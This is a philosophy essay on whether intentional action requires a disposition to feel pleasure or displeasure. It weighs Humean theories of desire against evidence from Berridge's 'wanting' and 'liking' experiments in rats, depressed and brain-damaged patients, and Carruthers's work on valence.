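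The same critic believes that blind habit and emotion can also motivate people without a desire. For example, a woman sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and turns towards her office out of habit. She has no wish to go there, and she groans when she notices. The Humean can say that she wanted to drive safely and get to the shop, and that the wrong turn was a slip rather than an intentional action. In other cases a habit serves a calm aversion. A man locks his front door every morning without thinking about burglars, but finding it open in the evening would alarm him.

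A harder case to explain is a man who moves to an office with automatic lights and still presses the switch whenever he leaves. He knows the switch does nothing, and it wouldn't bother him to find that he had forgotten to press it. The Humean might say that he has a faint desire to press it, or that he isn't really acting. The first answer needs evidence of some feeling, such as a slight discomfort when he walks past the switch. The second needs a reason, other than his lack of a desire, for denying that he acts.

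Emotion raises a different problem. A widow passes her husband's coat in the hall and presses her face into it. Neil Sinhababu mentions expressive actions like this as cases where it is hard to find a suitable belief about what the action would achieve. His first thesis allows for actions without a means-end belief, and he thinks emotions contain desires, so he can say that she just wanted to hold the coat. If he is wrong, she acted from grief and not from a desire, but she certainly acted with feeling. Her case might refute the claim that action requires desire, but it doesn't support the idea that human beings can act without affect, for which the man at the light switch is a better candidate.

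### What introspection can establish

The philosophers who discuss these examples also wrote them and chose which feelings to include. Darwall made Roberta shocked and dismayed because that is how most of us would react, and Sinhababu then used her dismay as evidence against him. If Darwall had written that she watched intently and came out determined to help, the Humean would have less to explain. Bagnoli says that people who describe the experience of deliberating differently will find Sinhababu's defence unconvincing. Readers can check the descriptions against their own experience, but they learn only about the decisions they remember.

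The actions people remember best are probably the emotional ones. People remember agonising over a promise or lying in bed when they should have got up, but few could say what they felt when they last filled a kettle. Even when someone does report that he felt nothing, he may have overlooked a faint feeling, or may have had a desire that nothing caused him to feel at the time. Introspection is therefore poor evidence that a desire was missing. It also doesn't give the Humean good evidence that a desire was present in the many actions nobody examines.

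The familiar cases support the view that feeling commonly accompanies motivation and that the same desires often explain both. But an affective Humean claims that human beings can't act without a disposition to feel, and however many people have both feelings and motives, someone else might have only motives. The Humean's case would be stronger if people could act only when whatever enables them to feel pleasure and displeasure was working. Healthy people can't find out whether this is so by watching themselves decide, because they can't switch off their capacity for feeling to see whether they would still act.

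## Evidence from patients and the laboratory

Illness, injury and drugs can change how much people feel, and researchers can then find out whether those people still act. An affective Humean should worry about anyone who has lost the disposition to feel but goes on pursuing goals. For such a person to refute the theory, three things must be true of him:

1. He acts intentionally. He chooses means that suit his goal and tries others if they fail.
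2. He has no disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure about his goal. The disposition is missing, not merely masked.
3. No other affective desire explains what he does.

Other desires are easy to overlook. If a man who no longer cares about money presses a button to win some in an experiment, he may want to please the experimenter or dread the awkwardness of refusing. The researchers have to rule out such motives unless he has lost the capacity for feeling altogether, in which case he could not have them.

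### "Wanting" and "liking" in rats

The best-known evidence that motivation and pleasure can occur separately comes from Kent Berridge's laboratory. Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the process that makes a reward attractive to an animal and leads the animal to pursue it, and "liking" for the animal's reaction when it gets the reward. He doesn't assume that the animal is conscious of either.

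Researchers measure "wanting" by how much a rat eats, what it chooses and how hard it works for food. To measure "liking", they run a solution into the rat's mouth through a tube and film its face. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws when they taste sugar, but gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies also make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Because the tube delivers the solution, researchers can use this test on a rat that makes no effort to eat.

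Rats that lose most of their dopamine will starve with food in front of them. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in 28 rats, and gave ten control rats an injection without the toxin. Twelve of the 28 refused all food throughout the tests, and the researchers had to feed them by tube. On average, these 12 had lost 90% of the dopamine in one brain area, the neostriatum, and 74% in another, the nucleus accumbens, and three of them had lost over 99% in both. Yet they made as many "liking" reactions to sugar as the control rats did, and like the controls they reacted more to a stronger solution.

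These reactions might have been reflexes, since rats still make them after the brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink, and after each drink injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings, both the depleted rats and the controls reacted to the drink mainly with disgust. Rats whose forebrains are disconnected don't learn this aversion. The forebrain must therefore still have been influencing the depleted rats' reactions, although this doesn't prove that they felt anything.

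According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such results count against Morillo's view that pleasure is the release of dopamine. They are compatible with the claim that action requires desire. The starving rats apparently enjoyed sugar but did nothing to get it, like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have feelings but never act. A critic of the affective theory needs the opposite case, in which an animal pursues something without feeling.

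Experiments that increase "wanting" come closer to this. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their neurons by 70%. When these mice ran along a track to a sweet reward, they set off sooner than normal mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But they didn't make more "liking" reactions to sugar. In another experiment that Berridge and Robinson describe, rats ate avidly while an electrode stimulated their lateral hypothalamus, but the stimulation, if anything, made them react to the food with more disgust.

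These results may not conflict with Sinhababu's claim that stronger desires cause more pleasure, because his claim is about the pleasure of imagining something or learning that it has become more likely. Carruthers calls this *anticipatory* pleasure and distinguishes it from *consummatory* pleasure, the enjoyment of something one already has. The face test measures only consummatory pleasure, so the mutant mice may have enjoyed running towards the reward more than normal mice did, even if they didn't enjoy eating it more. Researchers might be able to test this, because a signal that an animal has learned to associate with a pleasant taste can sometimes produce "liking" reactions by itself.

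### Rats that seek out pain

A recent experiment separates pursuit from enjoyment more sharply. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber with an electrified metal rod. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala, a region that can produce intense motivation for food and other rewards. In one group the laser activated neurons of every type, and in another only those with the D1 dopamine receptor. Control rats received the same laser light, but it did not activate their neurons.

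The control rats touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding over it and then kept away. The stimulated rats kept going back.

| | All neuron types | D1 neurons only | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks per day, days 1–3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Barrier crossings that ended in a shock, per 20-minute session | 12.4 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

When the researchers switched off the laser for a day, the stimulated rats touched the rod far less often. Their attraction to it returned when the laser came back on. About 40% of these rats never worked to turn on the laser when it was available without the rod, yet they were almost as strongly attracted to the rod as the others. This is evidence against the explanation that the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the stimulation.

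The barrier test suggests that this was more than a reflex, since the rats climbed over a barrier they had never seen before to reach the rod. But these rats could still feel, and the laser may have made the rod attractive to them before they touched it, even though the shocks still hurt, somewhat as people feel drawn to pick at a scab. The experiment shows that a mammal can repeatedly seek out something that hurts it, but not that the animal felt no attraction beforehand.

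Smithies discussed rats that eat food they seem to find disgusting, and likened them to Quinn's man with the radios. On his view, a rat that took pleasure in imagining the food would want it, but he thinks it more likely that the rat is motivated to eat without wanting to. He concludes that in either case Berridge's findings do not threaten a hedonic theory of desire.

His reply protects his account of desire, but an affective Humean can't use it without giving up the claim that action requires desire. If the rat's eating is an action, and the rat wants neither the food nor anything else that eating would get it, then it acts without a desire. Smithies can accept this because he already rejects the Humean theory. The Humean has to show that the rat took pleasure in the prospect of the food, that it had some other affective desire, or that it wasn't acting intentionally.

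Carruthers (2025), in *Affect-Caused Action*, gives some support to the view that the rat did not act intentionally. He argues that emotions and desires cause some actions directly, without any decision, and that these actions are in that sense not intentional. This may be true of a rat that eats whatever is in front of it while an electrode stimulates its brain. It is less plausible for a rat that climbs over a barrier to reach something on the other side. A Humean who restricts the theory to human beings can set both animals aside but should still be concerned, because the human brain has similar dopamine systems.

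### Working for rewards without much pleasure

Researchers can ask human subjects about wanting and liking separately. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that when drugs blocked people's dopamine receptors, or special diets reduced their dopamine, they said they wanted less food or less of a drug such as cocaine. They still rated the food or drug as equally pleasant, so in people too, motivation can fall without a loss of pleasure. The review suggests that people's wanting normally depends on how rewarding they find things, and that exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction.

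Addiction is a more promising example of motivation without pleasure, since some people keep taking a drug long after they have stopped enjoying it. But they may still crave the drug, dread withdrawal and feel relieved when they get a dose, and any of these feelings would be enough for an affective desire.

People with *anhedonia*, a reduced capacity for pleasure that is common in depression, might seem better candidates. Michael Treadway and colleagues (2009) asked 61 students to choose repeatedly between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task was to press a button 30 times in seven seconds with the index finger of the stronger hand, for $1. The hard task was to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for up to $4.30. Students who reported more anhedonia chose the hard task less often.

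Humeans would expect this result if people work for rewards because they look forward to them. But anti-Humeans can accept it too, since they don't deny that most people earn money because they want it. The students with the most anhedonia still chose tasks and pressed buttons, but they aren't counterexamples to the Humean theory, because their capacity for pleasure was only reduced and they may have wanted to help the researchers or finish quickly.

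*Why Don't You Try Harder?* describes an experiment that measured how much force people with major depression produced. Offering them more money didn't change the force, though they felt they had tried harder for larger sums. Emotional arousal did increase it, whether the emotion was positive or negative. The patients were clearly acting, and money wasn't motivating them as it normally would. But they hadn't lost all capacity for affect, since their emotions still changed how hard they tried.

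Even someone with complete anhedonia might not be a counterexample to the affective theory. Anhedonia is a loss of pleasure, and Sinhababu allows a desire to show itself through displeasure alone. A depressed man may take no pleasure in his job but go to work every morning because he can't bear the thought of letting his colleagues down. He would be a counterexample only if he had lost his capacity for displeasure as well, and many people with depression feel a great deal of displeasure.

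### People who rarely act unless someone asks them to

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain almost stop acting on their own initiative. They may sit for hours doing nothing, and when someone asks what they were thinking about, they answer "nothing". But they can often perform quite complicated tasks when asked. Neurologists call this condition *auto-activation deficit*, or loss of psychic self-activation.

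Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) studied 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, 13 people with Parkinson's disease and 13 healthy people. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In another, participants could win more money by squeezing harder. The patients with auto-activation deficit could adjust their grip when told to, but they hardly squeezed harder for more money. Yet their skin still sweated more when the sums were larger, which is a standard sign of emotional arousal.

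This suggests that the prospect of money still had some emotional effect on the patients but no longer energised their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some actual people may be like Strawson's Weather Watchers, because injuries have removed their dispositions to act but not to feel. The patients in Schmidt's study don't quite fit this description, because they still acted when someone told them to.

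The patients' obedience is the most interesting evidence for the debate about affective desire. Suppose one of them sorts a pile of post because his wife asks him to. He opens the bills, puts aside a letter for a neighbour and looks for a pen when he needs one. His behaviour is flexible enough to count as intentional. An anti-Humean might say that he acts only on the belief that his wife wants him to do it. A Humean might answer that he has a weak desire to please her, which moves him once she draws his attention to the job.

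We could test the Humean's explanation by telling the patient that he had accidentally thrown away something his wife needed. If he minded, he probably did want to please her. If he didn't mind, and nothing else about the task or her reaction could please or trouble him, he would be a serious counterexample. The sweating in Schmidt's study makes such a case less likely, because it suggests that some emotional responses survive. But sweating indicates arousal, not pleasure or displeasure, and the study didn't test whether the patients cared about pleasing the experimenters.

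In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) studied one man who had become profoundly apathetic after damage to the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. They tested his decisions by recording his eye movements and found that he was insensitive to rewards. Dopamine treatment reversed this. Since his sensitivity to rewards could return, his indifference may have been more like having a masked disposition to respond to them than lacking one. But this is only one patient, and treatment that restores responses to rewards doesn't necessarily work by restoring pleasure. In the rat experiments, dopamine affected "wanting" but not "liking".

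Thinking and motivation may recover separately. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) report this in one patient with loss of psychic self-activation, in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*. A Humean would welcome evidence that a person can think well but have little motivation. Refuting the Humean would require a patient who had lost the capacity for feeling but was still motivated.

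### Moral judgement after damage to the prefrontal cortex

The philosophical debate about brain damage has mostly concerned internalism about moral judgement. In 2003, Adina Roskies argued that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. These patients can reason normally about hypothetical moral problems, but they often behave irresponsibly. Many also lack the normal sweating response to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies concluded that they make genuine moral judgements that don't motivate them. Because they were injured as adults, she thought they still understood moral words as they had before.

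Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the evidence doesn't show this. The patients make bad decisions about money, work and relationships as well as about morality, so their problem may not be that moral judgements fail to motivate them. Answering a question about a hypothetical case also differs from judging, in a real situation, that one ought to do something now. A man might say in a clinic that people should keep their promises, but not think of this when he breaks one. Michael Cholbi objected that we may not be entitled to attribute moral beliefs to people whose behaviour shows so little sign of them.

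Roskies's critics are right that the clinical tests leave out the judgements that matter most to internalists. But even if she is right, her patients would have moral beliefs without motivation, which a Humean would expect of people who had lost the relevant desire. They don't act without desire, and they would also be evidence that human beings don't have besires.

These patients could instead count against the affective theory, since they act every day despite unusually weak feelings. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, reported that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer caused any reaction. He could list sensible options for dealing with a problem, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to classify some documents, which showed poor judgement but was still intentional behaviour.

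However, Elliot hadn't lost his feelings completely, since Damasio mentions rare, brief outbursts of anger. Other patients' emotions are more obvious. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) had seven people with ventromedial damage play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. Frustration seems a better explanation than a lack of feeling. In an experiment by Damasio and colleagues, patients who didn't sweat when they only looked at disturbing pictures did sweat when they had to describe them. They still had the disposition to respond, but it needed a different trigger.

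### Influence without reported feeling

Affect might influence people without their noticing it. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see, then let them pour themselves a drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt.

The faces affected how much participants drank only if they were already thirsty. Thirst is unpleasant, so these participants already had an affective desire, and the faces seem to have altered its influence. The faces may also have produced feelings, since a participant who reports no change in mood may have had a slight feeling that he didn't notice or soon forgot. Even so, the experiment makes it plausible that an unconscious affective process can change what people do.

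Carruthers (2025), in *Decision-Making and Goals*, gives such processes a central role in human decisions, arguing that *valence*, meaning pleasure or displeasure, is "the common currency of all decision-making". He draws on research into how people imagine the future and on neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain compares the values of options. Someone choosing between cycling to work and taking the bus has to compare cold weather, exercise, cost and the risk of being late. If imagining each of these produces some degree of pleasure or displeasure, she can weigh them on a single scale.

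This is a good explanation of how people compare such different considerations, and Carruthers supports it with scientific evidence. But it may not cover every decision, since Carruthers elsewhere calls the role of valence only "near-ubiquitous". *On Valence* describes valence as the common currency of "intuitive, non-discursive" decision-making, which doesn't depend on reasoning in words. The likeliest cases of action from belief alone do involve reasoning in words. A woman might tell herself that she has promised to visit her uncle, that promises bind, and that she must therefore go. Carruthers could reply that she goes only if valence favours going once her reasoning is over, but an affective Humean needs this to be true of every such decision.

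Carruthers also needs to explain actions that don't result from decisions. He recognises two kinds, habits and actions caused directly by affect. The second kind obviously involves affect, but habits are harder to explain. For example, a man may still press a light switch that he knows does nothing.

### Does unconscious valence count as feeling?

Carruthers allows for unconscious pleasure, whereas Strawson and Smithies explain desire in terms of conscious feeling. So even if every human decision involves valence, it doesn't follow that every decision involves a desire in their sense.

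Whether an unconscious state is an affective desire depends largely on whether the person could come to feel it. Suppose a man puts off phoning his sister because of a slight reluctance that he hasn't noticed. If he would feel uneasy as soon as he pictured the conversation, he has an ordinary affective desire that he isn't currently feeling. But if one of the unconscious gut signals that Carruthers describes influenced what the man ate, and nothing he could learn or imagine would make him feel anything about it, the signal would not be an affective desire.

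A Humean could decide that unconscious valence is enough. His theory would then fit Carruthers's evidence better, but it would no longer imply that agents must be able to feel. He would also need a way to identify valence that doesn't depend on what people choose. If "valence" just meant whatever brain signal determines a decision, it would be trivial that all decisions involve valence. Carruthers can meet this need, because he thinks valence also guides learning about what is good or bad for us, and has a subtle feel when it is conscious.

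Carruthers's account of intentions creates another difficulty. In *The Will*, he says that intentions are "cold", meaning that they involve no affect themselves. They also tend to sustain themselves and resist temptation. On Monday, for example, a woman imagines missing her holiday, dislikes the thought and decides to renew her passport on Friday. By Friday she may be carrying out her intention without thinking about the holiday.

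Normally she would still be disposed to feel dismayed if she learned that she couldn't go. But suppose that on Wednesday an injury destroyed her capacity for feeling and left her intention intact. If she filled in the form on Friday and corrected her mistakes, she would be acting without any disposition to feel. The case is imaginary, but if intentions are distinct from affective desires, it is hard to see why it would be impossible. A Humean could respond by claiming only that every human action can be traced back to an affective desire, whether or not the person still has it. This claim is weaker than Sinhababu's but not trivial.

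### Correlation, dependence and necessity

Feeling and action might be connected in three ways. They might be *correlated*, so that they usually occur together. Action might *causally depend* on feeling, so that changing what people feel changes what they do. Or feeling might be *necessary* for action, so that nobody could act without the capacity for it. An affective Humean needs feeling to be necessary, but most of the evidence supports only a weaker connection.

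Brain imaging often establishes only a correlation. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* reports that activity in the nucleus accumbens when people saw a food cue differed depending on whether they later accepted or declined the food. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex depended on whether they received juice. These results fit the distinction between "wanting" and "liking", but the researchers call their interpretation inferential and didn't ask people how much they enjoyed the juice. The study therefore can't show whether pleasure accompanied the brain activity or caused anyone's choice.

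Experiments that change the brain can show causal dependence, but we still have to identify what the behaviour depended on. Removing dopamine stopped rats from seeking food without reducing their apparent pleasure in sugar, so their food-seeking depended on dopamine and not simply on that pleasure. Elliot's trouble with decisions may have resulted from his loss of feeling, as Damasio believes. But the injury could have damaged his feelings and his ability to decide separately, just as a blow to the head might leave a man deaf and dizzy without the deafness causing the dizziness.

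Even if Elliot's decisions depended on feeling, feeling might not be necessary for action. Most people rely on sight to cross a room and stumble in the dark, but blind people cross rooms without sight. Similarly, people who normally rely on feeling to make decisions might manage without it by following rules, instructions or earlier plans. Patients with auto-activation deficit might do this when they follow instructions, if they have no affective desire to comply.

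To test for necessity, researchers could look for patients who have lost both pleasure and displeasure, as far as anyone can tell from their reports, behavior and bodily responses. They could give such a patient a task that takes several days and has unexpected obstacles, then leave him alone so that he has nobody to please. If he finished it, that would be strong evidence against the affective theory. If every such patient gave up, the theory would be much better supported, but researchers would still have to check that the injuries hadn't separately damaged the patients' ability to plan or to start moving.
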